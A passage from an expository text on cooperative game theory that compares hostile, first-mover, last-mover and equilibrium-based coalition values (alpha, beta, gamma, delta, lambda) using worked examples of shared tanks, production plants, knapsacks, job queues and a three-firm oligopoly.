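If S always gives way, randomising raises alpha from 0 to 1/2 and lowers beta from 1 to 1/2. S can choose its slot by tossing a coin, which gives it an even chance of avoiding the outsiders whichever slot they choose. The outsiders can also toss a coin, and if S does not see the result, it cannot do better than an even chance. S can be sure of 1 only if it knows which slot the outsiders have taken, not just the odds.

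The modeller has to take the rule for who gives way from the facts of the case. In a booking system that serves people in order, whoever moves second gives way. But a freight company whose trains must wait for passenger trains gives way even if it booked its route months earlier, so a value calculated as if it could keep its plan is too high. Sometimes both sides lose, as when a machine rejects both of two conflicting bookings. Then S's values are the same as when S always gives way, but the clash hurts the outsiders too, so they have less reason to cause one.

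### Two meanings of alpha and beta

Atay and Trudeau attach the two letters to the opposite orders of moves from Aumann and Chakrabarti and colleagues.

| Who commits first | Name here and in Aumann | Name in Atay and Trudeau |
|---|---|---|
| S | Alpha (maximin) | Beta |
| The outsiders | Beta (minimax) | Alpha |

The formulas may not show which convention an author uses. Atay and Trudeau write their alpha with the maximum outside and the minimum inside, as in the classical maximin. But S maximises over a set that depends on what the outsiders have already chosen, so S cannot choose first. Their verbal description of the order of moves is clearer.

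In the terms used here, their results on these values are:

- Under a negative externality, beta ≤ last-mover value ≤ first-mover value = alpha.
- Under a positive externality, alpha = beta = first-mover value ≤ last-mover value.

The last-mover value here is the minimum version, which is what S gets after the outsiders do what is best for themselves and break ties against S. Beta cannot be higher than this value, because hostile outsiders can choose any feasible plan, including the ones that are best for themselves. For growers 1 and 2 with the shared tank, beta is 0, the last-mover value is 9, and the first-mover value and alpha are both 14.

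The word "maximin" can be misleading because alpha, the cautious value in the classical setting, is the highest of these values under a negative feasibility externality. A coalition that treats alpha as a guaranteed minimum may get much less.

### Would outsiders harm themselves to hurt S?

The main objection to assuming hostile outsiders is that their threats may not be credible. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, object to the "extreme pessimism" of the alpha-core. They find it hard to see, for example, why a cartel should fear that the remaining firms will flood the market and drive profits to zero.

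Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, production is free, and two of the three firms in a market form a cartel. The third firm can produce 12 units and push the price to zero, so the cartel's alpha and beta values are both 0. But if each side chose its most profitable output given the other's, each would sell 4 units at a price of 4 and earn 16. Holding the cartel to 0 would therefore also reduce the third firm's own profit from 16 to 0.

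Atay and Trudeau support the same objection with a production example in which hostile buyers reduce the value of every coalition except N to zero.

Repeated play is a possible answer, since outsiders might accept a loss now to deter others later. But Aumann's result on repeated games does not establish this, because his equilibrium requires that no coalition would gain by deviating but not that the outsiders would want to carry out the punishment.

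The objection matters only when the outsiders' most harmful plan differs from their most profitable one. In the plant example, the outsiders would use 8 units anyway, because each unit is worth 1 to them, so beta does not depend on spite. For growers 1 and 2, the gap between the last-mover value of 9 and the beta of 0 comes entirely from spite. Computing both values shows how much the result depends on assuming that outsiders try to hurt the coalition.

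Currarini and Marini reply that a hostile value is a lower bound, not a forecast. That is a good reply when the question is whether a division is stable. If a division gives S less than its beta, S can do better by leaving even if the outsiders do their worst, provided S can see their plan and respond. So a division outside the beta-core is unstable whatever the outsiders want. But being in the beta-core is only weak evidence that a division is stable. In the tank example, any grower can empty the tank, so beta is 0 for every coalition except N. The beta-core therefore contains every division of the 15 that gives nobody a negative amount, including one that gives everything to grower 3.

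The reply is much weaker when the values are used to compute a payment. The Shapley value averages the differences between coalitions' values, so a lower bound directly affects what each grower is paid. If every coalition except N has a value of 0, each grower gets 5. With the last-mover values, they get 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Grower 3 gets 0.5 more with the zero values because they treat wasting the water as a real option.

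Hostile values have the practical advantage of requiring less information. To compute beta, a modeller needs to know what the outsiders can do but not what they would gain from it. A coalition whose rivals keep their revenues secret may therefore be able to compute its beta but not its last-mover value. A coalition that wants to promise its creditors a minimum payment may also prefer the hostile value because it is lower.

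### The knapsack problem

Hostile outsiders also appear in operations research. In a knapsack problem, a group chooses which goods to put into a container of limited size. When several people benefit from the contents, they also have to divide the total revenue. Arribillaga and Bergantiños (2021), in *Cooperative and axiomatic approaches to the knapsack allocation problem*, describe a game from the earlier literature in which the value of S is its revenue when the knapsack contains the worst possible selection for S. They call this the pessimistic game. S has no choice to make, so the order of moves is irrelevant and alpha equals beta.

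The realistic game is an alternative in which the outsiders fill the knapsack in the way that is best for themselves. If several selections are equally good for them, S gets the one it prefers.

For example, suppose three firms have a joint budget that can pay for two of three projects. The revenues below satisfy the conditions of an example in their paper:

| Project | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
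|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The best choice for the group is b and c, for a total of 14. The two games give these values:

| Coalition | Pessimistic game | Realistic game |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 3 | 8 |
| {3} | 2 | 6 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 8 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 5 | 9 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 14 | 14 |

To limit firm 2 to 3, firms 1 and 3 would have to choose projects a and c, which would earn them 1 + 2 = 3. They could earn 6 by choosing b and c, and firm 2 would then get 8. Using the pessimistic value therefore means assuming that firms 1 and 3 would give up half their revenue to hurt firm 2.

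Arribillaga and Bergantiños show that in both games the core contains the division in which each firm keeps its revenue from the best selection, here 0, 8 and 6. In the realistic game, this is the only division in the core, because firms 2 and 3 can demand 8 and 6, the whole total. In the pessimistic game, they can demand only 3 and 2, so firm 1 could receive as much as 9, even though its only project is not chosen.

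The Shapley value gives firm 1 about 3.3 in the pessimistic game and 1.7 in the realistic game. Some compensation for firm 1 may be fair, since the group leaves out the only project that benefits it. Arribillaga and Bergantiños think it a little unfair that firms in this position can get nothing. But the extra 1.7 in the pessimistic game comes from threats that firms would lose money by carrying out. If the group wants to compensate firm 1, it can do so openly by choosing a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum share.

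## First-mover and last-mover values: outsiders who pursue their own gain

The hostile values assume that outsiders will give up revenue to hurt S. Suppose instead that outsiders maximize their own revenue, regardless of the effect on S. Their actions are then credible, because no other feasible action would earn them more. Atay and Trudeau define two values under this assumption. The first-mover value is what S earns by choosing before the outsiders, and the last-mover value is what it earns by choosing after them.

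### The two definitions

With only feasibility externalities, the first-mover value, v_F(S), is the same as alpha, the most S can earn while the outsiders are inactive.

The last-mover value takes two steps. While S is inactive, the outsiders pick a plan that maximises their own total revenue. S then sees their plan, b, and picks its best plan from those still open to it. Let g(b) be what S earns this way:

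g(b) = max over a in f_S(b) of R_S(a).

If the outsiders have only one best plan, the last-mover value is g at that plan. If they have several, they do not care which one they carry out, but S might. Let B be the set of the outsiders' best plans. The last-mover value then has a minimum and a maximum version:

v_Lmin(S) = min over b in B of g(b),

v_Lmax(S) = max over b in B of g(b).

In the minimum version, the outsiders break ties against S, and in the maximum version, they break ties in its favour. In the same notation, the first-mover value is g(⊖).

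The outsiders' revenue depends only on their own actions, and S has to fit in with what they have already done. They therefore choose as if S did not exist and earn their own first-mover value, v_F(N\S).

In their 2024 preprint, Atay and Trudeau compare this approach to subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which each player's action must be optimal when they take it. Under this approach, outsiders do not sacrifice their own gain to help or harm a coalition. For example, a household cannot count on a neighbour running a power line past its door unless the neighbour would build that line anyway.

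### Three buyers and rising costs

Atay and Trudeau illustrate these values with three buyers who share a production plant. The first unit the plant produces costs 0, the second costs 1, the third costs 2, and so on, so the x-th unit costs x − 1. The buyers value their units as follows, and further units are worth nothing to them:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
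| Buyer 2 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Buyer 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Each group pays only for the units it takes, at the lowest costs that earlier buyers have not covered. It therefore does best by buying its most valuable units first and stopping when the next unit would cost more than it is worth.

For all three buyers, the list is 12, 12, 8, 6, 6, 4, 3, and the costs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. The first five units gain 12, 11, 6, 3 and 2, and the sixth would lose 1, so v(N) = 34.

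If buyer 1 goes first, its two units cost 0 and 1, and it gains (6 − 0) + (3 − 1) = 8.

If buyer 1 goes last, buyers 2 and 3 choose as if they were alone. They value successive units at 12, 12, 8, 6 and 4, and the units cost 0 to 4, so their gains are 12, 11, 6, 3 and 0, for a total of 32. The fifth unit is worth what it costs, so they do equally well buying four or five. If they buy five, the next unit costs 5, and buyer 1 gains 6 − 5 = 1. If they buy four, the next unit costs 4, and buyer 1 gains 6 − 4 = 2. A second unit is not worth buying for buyer 1 in either case. Buyer 1's last-mover value is therefore 1 in the minimum version and 2 in the maximum version.

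If buyers 2 and 3 were hostile, they could reduce buyer 1's payoff to 0 by buying six units, which would raise the cost of the next one to 6. But the sixth unit would be useless to them, and they would pay 15 for units worth 42 to them, earning 27 instead of 32.

If buyer 3 goes first, it gains 12 + 7 + 2 = 21. If it goes last, buyers 1 and 2 buy before it. Their combined values for successive units are 12, 6, 6 and 3, which give gains of 12, 5, 4 and 0, so they are indifferent between buying three units and four. If they buy three, buyer 3 faces costs of 3, 4 and 5, buys two units and gains 9 + 4 = 13. If they buy four, it faces costs of 4, 5 and 6, buys two units and gains 8 + 3 = 11.

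Buyers 2 and 3 together gain 32 by going first. If they go last, buyer 1 has already taken two units, so the next ones cost 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They buy four and gain 10 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 24. To reduce their gain to 0, buyer 1 would have to buy twelve units for 66, although it values them at only 9. It would then lose 57 instead of gaining 8.

The same method gives the remaining entries:

| Coalition | First-mover value | Last-mover value, maximum | Last-mover value, minimum | Hostile outsiders choose first (beta) |
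|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| {2} | 17 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| {3} | 21 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 21 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 24 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 32 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Buyer 1 loses at least three quarters of its first-mover value by going last, while buyers 2 and 3 together lose only a quarter of theirs. Buyer 1's units are worth little, so a modest rise in cost removes most of its gain.

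### Ties

Buyers 2 and 3 earn 32 whether they buy four units or five, but buyer 1's value is 2 if they buy four and 1 if they buy five. The three buyers' total is therefore 34 if buyers 2 and 3 buy four units, the most the three could earn by cooperating, and 33 if they buy five.

The last-mover value can jump when the buyers' valuations change slightly. If buyer 3's third unit were worth 4.01 instead of 4, buyers 2 and 3 would definitely buy five units and buyer 1 would get 1. If it were worth 3.99, they would definitely buy four and buyer 1 would get 2. The first-mover values would change by at most 0.01. A modeller who has only estimated the valuations should therefore look for near-ties as well as exact ones, and treat the range from 1 to 2 as the answer.

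If pumping costs nothing, grower 3 in the tank example earns 4 whether it draws two units or draws all four and wastes two. Because of this tie, the minimum last-mover value of growers 1 and 2 is 0, the same as their hostile value. The earlier figure of 9 is correct only if pumping an extra unit costs grower 3 something, however little.

One argument for the maximum version is that S could offer the outsiders a tiny payment to break the tie in its favour. Buyer 1 would pay 0.01 to gain 1. But v(S) is meant to be what S gets without the outsiders' cooperation, and if payments are allowed, there is no reason to allow only tiny ones. In the preprint, Atay and Trudeau consider larger payments. S arrives after the outsiders have chosen and can pay them to undo their choice, after which everyone follows the best joint plan. The outsiders will not accept less than v_F(N\S), which they already have.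 S will not pay more than v(N) − v_L(S), because it would then do better by moving last without a deal. S therefore ends up with an amount between v_L(S) and v(N) − v_F(N\S).

For buyer 2, the outsiders have 24, so this range runs from 9 to 34 − 24 = 10. For buyers 2 and 3 together, it runs from 24 to 34 − 8 = 26. In this example, letting late arrivals renegotiate raises their values by at most 2, much less than they would gain by going first.

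### Proving the rankings

The rankings listed in the previous section are easy to prove, because all these values are values of the function g at different plans of the outsiders:

- The hostile value, beta, is the lowest value of g over every plan the outsiders could carry out while S is inactive.
- The two last-mover values are the lowest and highest values of g over B, the plans that are best for the outsiders.
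- The first-mover value, which equals alpha, is g(⊖).

Since B contains only some of the outsiders' plans, the minimum over B cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them. So whatever the sign of the externality,

beta ≤ v_Lmin(S) ≤ v_Lmax(S).

Under a negative externality, every plan that S can carry out after the outsiders have acted is also open to it when they are inactive. Its best plan from the larger set earns at least as much, so g(b) ≤ g(⊖) for every b. This holds for the plans in B too, which gives

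beta ≤ v_Lmin(S) ≤ v_Lmax(S) ≤ v_F(S) = alpha.

Buyer 1's values, 0, 1, 2 and 8, show that all three inequalities can be strict for the same coalition.

Under a positive externality, the outsiders' actions never remove any of S's plans, so g(b) ≥ g(⊖) for every b. The lowest value of g is then g(⊖), which the outsiders can impose by staying inactive. So the hostile value equals the first-mover value, and

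beta = alpha = v_F(S) ≤ v_Lmin(S) ≤ v_Lmax(S).

If the sign is mixed, only the comparison between beta and the other values still holds, and the first-mover value can be above or below the last-mover values.

### Moving partly before and partly after the outsiders

In the preprint, Atay and Trudeau allow split orders, in which part of a coalition S moves before the outsiders and part after them. The early movers anticipate the effect on everyone else and maximise the total for S. The outsiders see what the early movers did but choose as if the late movers were inactive.

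The outsiders move only once, all together. If some of them held back, the group would generally get less than it could, and the modeller would in effect be choosing a hostile or generous plan for them.

#### Negative externalities

Splitting S into early and late movers cannot give it more than its first-mover value. Whatever the two groups do, their combined plan is feasible after the outsiders' plan. Under a negative externality, it is also feasible when the outsiders are inactive, so S could have carried it out by moving first.

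With rising costs, for example, suppose buyer 3 goes first, buyer 1 next and buyer 2 last. Buyer 3 buys three units and gains 21. The next unit costs 3, so buyer 1 buys one. Buyer 2 then buys two units, at costs of 4 and 5, and gains 8 + 1 = 9. Together, buyers 2 and 3 gain 30, less than the 32 they get by going first but more than the 24 they get by going last.

Splitting S also usually gives it at least its last-mover value. Suppose that when S goes last, the outsiders choose plan b and S replies with plan a. If S is split instead, its early movers can open with their part of a. The outsiders can still carry out b, because b is compatible with all of a, and they have no options that they lacked when they went first, so b is still a best plan for them. If b is their only best plan, they choose it, the late movers complete a, and S gets at least its last-mover value.

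Atay and Trudeau state this result for all negative externalities, but it can fail if the outsiders have several best plans. Suppose a field has two halves. Players 1 and 3 each have a small tent, and both fit in one half. Player 2 has a large tent that needs a whole half. Pitching a tent anywhere is worth 1 to its owner. If players 1 and 2 go last, player 1 pitches next to player 3, player 2 takes the other half, and the pair gets 2. If player 1 goes first, player 3 does not mind which half it uses, and in the minimum version it takes the empty one. Player 2 then has no room, and the pair gets 1.

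If player 1 moves first, player 3 can break the tie in a way that hurts the coalition. When outsiders have ties, a modeller who needs a true lower limit should therefore check the split orders as well as the last-mover value.

#### Positive externalities

Going first is always the worst order for S under a positive externality, even with ties. Suppose a is S's best plan when it goes first. If S is split, the early movers can carry out their part of a, and the late movers can carry out theirs whatever the outsiders do. So every split gives S at least its first-mover value.

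But going last is not always best. The early movers can sometimes change what the outsiders do in a way that helps the late movers. Atay and Trudeau show this by keeping the three buyers' valuations but changing the costs, so that the first unit costs 14, the second 9, the third 7, the fourth 3, and every later unit 1. Later buyers now pay less.

Together, the three buyers take seven units, which are worth 51 and cost 36, so v(N) = 15. No buyer would buy alone, because even buyers 2 and 3 would each pay 14 for a first unit worth 12, and their further units would add to the loss.

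If buyers 2 and 3 go first, they buy five units, worth 42, at a cost of 34, and gain 8. If they go last, buyer 1 faces the full starting costs and buys nothing, so they gain 8 again.

Suppose buyer 3 goes first and buyer 2 goes last. Buyer 3 pays 30 for three units worth 24 and loses 6. The next two units cost 3 and 1, so buyer 1 buys both and gains (6 − 3) + (3 − 1) = 5. Buyer 2 then pays 1 for each of its two units and gains 11 + 5 = 16. Buyers 2 and 3 together get 16 − 6 = 10.

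The extra 2 comes from buyer 1. When the pair goes first, buyer 1 follows and pays 1 for each of its two units. In the split order, buyer 1 pays 3 for one unit and 1 for the other. The three buyers consume the same seven units and gain 15 in total either way, but buyer 1 covers 2 more of the cost in the split order.

If buyer 2 goes first and buyer 3 goes last, the pair can get at most 9. To reach 9, buyer 2 has to buy a third unit it has no use for, because otherwise buyer 1 would find the next units too expensive and buy none.

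Buyers 1 and 2 together gain nothing by going first, because the units cost more than they are worth to the pair. They also gain nothing by going last, because buyer 3 does not buy when it goes first. But they can gain if buyer 1 goes first alone and buys one unit for 14, at a loss of 8. Buyer 3 then faces costs of 9, 7 and 3, buys three units and gains 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Buyer 2 then pays 1 for each of its units and gains 16, so the pair gains 8.

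Buyers 1 and 3 also gain nothing by going first or last. Their best split is for buyer 1 to open with two units, which are worth 9 and cost 23, a loss of 14. Buyer 2 then buys two units at 7 and 3, and buyer 3 buys three at 1 each, gaining 11 + 7 + 3 = 21. The pair therefore gets 21 − 14 = 7.

The preprint mistakenly gives 11 for this pair. Reaching 11 would require buyer 1 to take one unit and buyer 2 to take the next two, at prices of 9 and 7. But buyer 2 values those units at 12 and 6, so it gains 3 by buying one and only 2 by buying both. It would therefore buy one, leaving buyers 1 and 3 with 5.

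| Coalition | Highest value over all orders | Last-mover value | First-mover value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| {2} or {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| {1, 2} | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 15 | 15 | 15 |

These figures assume that each mover pays only for its own units and that the outsiders cannot wait. The second assumption is strong when later buyers pay less. In the split order for buyers 1 and 2, buyer 3 gains 5 by buying straight after buyer 1. If it could let buyer 2 go ahead, buyer 2 would take one unit at 9, and buyer 3 would then pay 7, 3 and 1 and gain 13. If buyer 2 could also wait, each would want the other to go first. The last-mover value has the same weakness under a positive externality, because it assumes that outsiders go first when they would rather go last.

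#### When a split can help

According to the preprint's conclusion, a split order can beat going last only if two conditions hold. S must care about exactly what the outsiders do, not only whether they are active. The early movers must also be able to change what the outsiders choose.

The first condition fails when several households want a connection to one power station. Once a neighbour has a connection, it does not matter to S how the neighbour got it. The second condition fails in the production example if each buyer needs a fixed number of units whatever the price, because an early purchase by S then cannot make the outsiders buy more.

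With two power stations, both conditions can hold. Suppose household 2 can use power only from station A, while households 1 and 3 can use power from A or B. A link to A costs 5 for household 1 and 10 each for households 2 and 3. A link from household 3 to B costs 8. Household 3 can link to household 1 or household 2 for 1, and any other link costs at least 10.

Households 1 and 2 pay 15 if they go first, since each needs its own link to A. If they go last, household 3 has already connected to B. Household 1 joins household 3 for 1, but household 2 still pays 10 to reach A, for a total of 11. If household 1 goes first and links to A for 5, household 3 will join household 1 for 1 instead of paying 8. Household 2 can then go last and reach A through household 3 for 1, so the pair pays 6.

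#### Which upper limit to use

In the 2026 version of their paper, Atay and Trudeau define the limits by the order of moves and omit the split orders used in the preprint. Under a negative externality, the pessimistic value is v_Lmin and the optimistic value is v_F. Under a positive externality, the pessimistic value is v_F and the optimistic value is v_Lmax. The optimistic value of buyers 2 and 3 with falling costs is therefore 8 in the 2026 version and 10 in the preprint.

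The 2026 definition is easier to compute, and it agrees with the wider search in many standard problems, including connections to a single source. But under a positive externality, 8 is the most buyers 2 and 3 can expect only by convention, since they can get 10 with better timing. To rule out a better result for a coalition, a modeller should check the two conditions and, if both hold, search the split orders.

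### When players also harm each other directly

So far, the outsiders have affected only which plans S can carry out. If they also affect what those plans are worth, the modeller has to decide who bears the harm, and moving last may no longer be the worst position for S, even when no ties among the outsiders' best plans affect the result.

The preprint's four-job queue, mentioned earlier, is an example. The machine runs one job per period, all four jobs have to run within four periods, and waiting costs each player 1 per period. The jobs in slots 1 and 2 share a calibration, and so do the jobs in slots 3 and 4. The damage from sharing depends on the pair:

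| Jobs that share a calibration | Damage to each job |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 |

Suppose S consists of players 1 and 2. Atay and Trudeau calculate its pessimistic value by making S pay for all the damage in any pair it completes, including damage to the outsiders' jobs. The outsiders do not pay for damage to S's jobs.

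**If S goes last,** players 3 and 4 choose slots 1 and 3, where their waiting cost is 4 and S bears the damage when it fills the gaps. Taking slots 1 and 2 would lower their waiting cost to 3 but add 8 for damaging each other. S gets slots 2 and 4, with a waiting cost of 6. It can pair job 1 with job 3 and job 2 with job 4, for total damage of 6 + 10 = 16, or pair job 2 with job 3 and job 1 with job 4, for 0 + 8 = 8. It chooses the second arrangement, so its value is −6 − 8 = −14.

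If player 1 goes first and player 2 goes last, player 1 can do no better than take slot 1. Players 3 and 4 then put job 3 in slot 2, next to job 1, and job 4 in slot 3. This costs them 5 for waiting and 3 for the damage to job 3, whereas taking slots 3 and 4 would cost them 7 for waiting and 8 for damage. Player 2 is left with slot 4, next to job 4. S's costs are 5 for waiting, 3 for the damage to job 1, and 10 for the damage to jobs 2 and 4, so its value is −18, below its last-mover value of −14.

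Going first, by contrast, is still best. Players 1 and 2 take slots 1 and 2 and do not damage each other, so their only cost is 3 for waiting. In the preprint, Atay and Trudeau expect this to hold generally if both kinds of externality are negative and S causes more harm when others are also active.

#### Whom to charge

The −18 depends on the rule for who pays. Suppose that whoever completes a pair, whether an outsider or a member of S, pays for all the damage in it. Players 3 and 4 still put job 3 next to job 1, but they now pay for the damage to job 1. S then gets −15 from the split order and still gets −14 from going last.

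Suppose instead that every player bears the damage to their own job. The outsiders now have a reason to look ahead, because nobody will compensate them for the damage S causes. If S goes last, the outsiders still take slots 1 and 3, and S pairs job 2 with job 3 and job 1 with job 4. S loses 6 from waiting and 4 from the damage to job 1, so its value is −10. If player 1 goes first, the outsiders would lose 5 by leaving job 4 to share with job 2, so they put job 4 next to job 1, and job 3 shares with job 2 without loss to anyone. S loses 5 from waiting and 4 from the damage to job 1, so its value is −9.

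| Who pays for damage | S goes last | Player 1 goes first, player 2 last |
|---|---|---|
| S pays for all damage in pairs it completes; outsiders never compensate S | −14 | −18 |
| Whoever completes a pair pays for all the damage in it | −14 | −15 |
| Each player bears the damage to their own job | −10 | −9 |

In all the figures, ties go against S. Going last is worse than this split only under the third rule, so the modeller has to choose the rule before working out which order gives the lower limit.

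Environmental law offers more than one principle for making that choice. Béal, Lowing and Munich (2024), in *Sharing the cost of cleaning up non-point source pollution*, derive one cost-sharing rule from the principle that polluters should pay and another from the principle that those who benefit from the clean-up should pay. Trudeau and Rosenthal (2025), in *The pipeline externalities problem*, study a pipeline in which the flow through each section causes damage. They divide the damage at each location among the downstream users, whom the flow serves. According to Atay and Trudeau, an earlier version of that work made a coalition compensate outsiders for the pollution its use caused, and in that setting a coalition's value was highest when it went first and lowest when it went last.

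The values of S and of the outsiders should follow the same rule, whichever one the modeller chooses. To check this, the modeller can add the two sides' values for the same order of moves and compare the sum with the actual total. If S goes last in the four-job queue, the jobs' waiting costs are 10 and the damage is 8, so the total is −18. S and the outsiders get −14 and −4 under the first rule, and −10 and −8 under the third. Both pairs add up to −18. But if S counted only the damage to its own jobs, while the outsiders assumed that S would compensate them, the values would be −10 and −4, and their sum of −14 would leave out 4 of the damage.

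## Outsiders who act separately or respond in equilibrium

The values so far treat the outsiders as one block that moves before or after S. But when a firm leaves a cartel, the remaining firms may go back to competing with each other, and all the firms may set their output at the same time. Ray and Vohra point out that a firm considering standing alone must predict whether the others will form a smaller cartel. Economists who study cartels and treaties use three values, gamma, delta and lambda, which are based on different predictions.

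### Three values for one market

In the three-firm market from the discussion of hostile outsiders, production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. If all three firms cooperate, they sell 6 units at a price of 6 and earn 36, the highest total profit possible in this market. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) gives general formulas for the three values in markets of this type.

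Under the **gamma** definition, the outsiders stop cooperating with one another when coalition S leaves. S and each outsider then choose at the same time, and the gamma value is S's total payoff in the Nash equilibrium. S acts as one player that maximises its members' total payoff, an idea that Currarini and Marini trace to Ichiishi. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens introduced the gamma value in the 1990s to study pollution treaties.

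If firm 1 leaves, three firms compete. A firm that sells y units while its rivals sell Y in total earns y(12 − Y − y), which is largest at y = (12 − Y)/2. When every firm does this, each sells 3 units, the price is 3, and firm 1 earns 9. If firms 1 and 2 leave together, there are two sellers, and the pair earns 16, as before.

Under the **delta** definition, the outsiders stay together and choose at the same time as S. If firm 1 leaves, it faces one merged rival instead of two separate ones, so it earns 16.

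Under the **lambda** definition, S commits to its output first, and the outsiders then reply separately. If firm 1 sells y units, each of the other two sells (12 − y)/3, and the price is also (12 − y)/3. Firm 1's profit is y(12 − y)/3, which reaches its maximum of 12 at y = 6. In general, with k separate outsiders the price is (12 − y)/(k + 1), so S always sells 6 units and earns 36/(k + 1). A pair has one outsider and earns 18.

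Currarini and Marini note that S could also follow instead of leading, and that the outsiders could stay together in either case. This gives six values for a single firm:

| What happens when S leaves | One firm | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outsiders lead and S follows | 4 | 9 |
| Merged outsiders lead and S follows | 9 | 9 |
| Everyone chooses at once, outsiders separate (gamma) | 9 | 16 |
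| Everyone chooses at once, outsiders merged (delta) | 16 | 16 |
| S leads and separate outsiders follow (lambda) | 12 | 18 |
| S leads and merged outsiders follow | 18 | 18 |

The cartel's stability depends on whether we use the gamma, delta or lambda values. With the gamma values, the core contains every division of the 36 available that gives each firm at least 9, such as (18, 9, 9). The pairs' values of 16 add no further constraint, because two firms with at least 9 each already have at least 18. With the delta values, each firm can demand 16, or 48 in total, so the core is empty. With the lambda values, each firm can demand 12, which adds up to exactly 36, so (12, 12, 12) is the only division in the core.

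The lambda result holds for any number of identical firms. With n firms, one that leads n − 1 separate followers earns 36/n, an equal share of the joint profit. The result changes if the firms have different costs, a case covered in *Stackelberg Oligopoly Games* by Driessen, Lardon and Hou. Suppose firm 3's cost per unit is higher by 1. Leading alone, firms 1 and 2 can each earn about 14.1 and firm 3 can earn 6.75, for a total of about 34.9. The joint profit is still 36, because the cartel can leave all the production to the cheaper firms. After each firm gets what it could earn as leader, about 1.1 remains, and the core contains every way of sharing it.

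### How the values rank

Alpha is never more than beta when no player's choice restricts another's. *Cores of games with positive externalities* (Chander, 2010) extends this ranking to gamma with a short proof. Under the beta definition, outsiders choose the actions that leave S with the least after its best reply. Their equilibrium actions are among the options, and S's best reply to those earns it the gamma value, so beta cannot be more than gamma.

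Lambda is at least as high as gamma, provided the outsiders have only one equilibrium reply to each action of S. S can commit to the action it would take in the gamma equilibrium, the outsiders will reply with their own equilibrium actions, and S gets its gamma value. It may do better with another action. So

alpha ≤ beta ≤ gamma ≤ lambda.

For a single firm in the market, these values are 0, 0, 9 and 12. Higher values let coalitions claim more, which leaves fewer stable divisions. Chakrabarti and colleagues state the result in terms of cores, with the lambda-core contained in the gamma-core, the gamma-core in the beta-core, and the beta-core in the alpha-core. Delta has no fixed place in this order. In this market, the delta value is above the lambda value for a single firm and below it for a pair.

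The outsiders may have several equilibrium replies to an action by coalition S, or none. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a generalised lambda value for these cases. The value of S is its highest payoff over all its own actions and the outsiders' equilibrium replies to them. If the outsiders have no equilibrium reply to any of S's actions, the value is minus infinity, so S has no claim.

This tie-breaking rule can determine the result. In one of their examples, each player chooses a status level a between 0 and 1 and receives a² − a plus the average level of the other players. Since a² − a is 0 at both ends and negative in between, every player is indifferent between 0 and 1. With three players, all three together get 3 under either rule. If outsiders break ties in favour of S, they choose 1, so a player alone gets 1 and the only division in the core is (1, 1, 1). If they break ties against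 S, they choose 0, so a player alone gets 0, a pair gets 1, and the core also contains (2, 1, 0).

Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that the generalised lambda-core is non-empty for a narrow class of games. Each payoff must be a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action, and some equilibrium must maximise the players' total payoff. Each player must also have an action that is best for every player, so these games contain little conflict.

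### Would the outsiders stay together?

Gamma and delta each assume a particular grouping of the outsiders. The partition function, which Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced in 1963, makes no such assumption. It assigns a number v(S; P) to each coalition S and each partition P that includes S, where a partition is a division of all the players into separate groups. In the market, firm 1's value is 9 if firms 2 and 3 are separate and 16 if they are together. Gamma uses 9 and delta uses 16.

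The partition function can also show which grouping the outsiders would prefer. After firm 1 has left, firms 2 and 3 earn a combined 16 if they stay together and 18 (9 each) if they separate. They earn less together because firm 1 expands when they cut their output. Currarini and Marini cite a 1983 finding by Stephen Salant and colleagues that a merger in this kind of market is profitable only if it includes roughly 80% of the firms. Firm 1's delta value of 16 therefore depends on firms 2 and 3 staying together, even though they would earn 2 more in total by separating.

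#### Using the core to predict the outsiders

In 2003, Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström published a way to predict the grouping. As they summarise it in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games* (2010), once S has formed, the outsiders settle on an outcome in the core of the smaller game that remains. Finding that core requires the values of the coalitions in the smaller game, which depend on the cores of still smaller games, so the calculation starts with one remaining player and works upwards. If the smaller game has several core outcomes, S's value is the lowest payoff it gets in any of them.

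In the three-firm market, this method gives the gamma values. After firm 1 leaves, no division of 16 can give firms 2 and 3 at least 9 each, so they separate and firm 1 gets 9.

The method can also give the delta values. Chander reports an example by Eric Maskin in which any two of three players can produce a good that also benefits the third:

| Grouping | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three together | 24 |
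| a and b together, c alone | 12 for the pair, 9 for c |
| a and c together, b alone | 13 for the pair, 9 for b |
| b and c together, a alone | 14 for the pair, 9 for a |
| All three separate | 0 each |

If player a leaves, b and c can earn 14 together or nothing separately, so they stay together and a gets 9. By the same reasoning, b or c would get 9 by leaving. These amounts add up to 27, but only 24 is available, so no division is stable. With the gamma values, each player alone would get 0, and the core would contain (8, 8, 8) among many other divisions.

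Chander defends the gamma values even here. In his model, if no coalition forms in one period, the players try again in the next. If player a stays out, b and c can refuse to form a pair and wait for an agreement among all three. Any division in the gamma-core gives b and c at least 14 in total, and (8, 8, 8) gives them 16. Player a then has nothing to gain by staying out. This argument requires that b and c lose little by waiting. If they need the good this year, player a can expect them to go ahead as a pair.

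#### When the prediction is not unique

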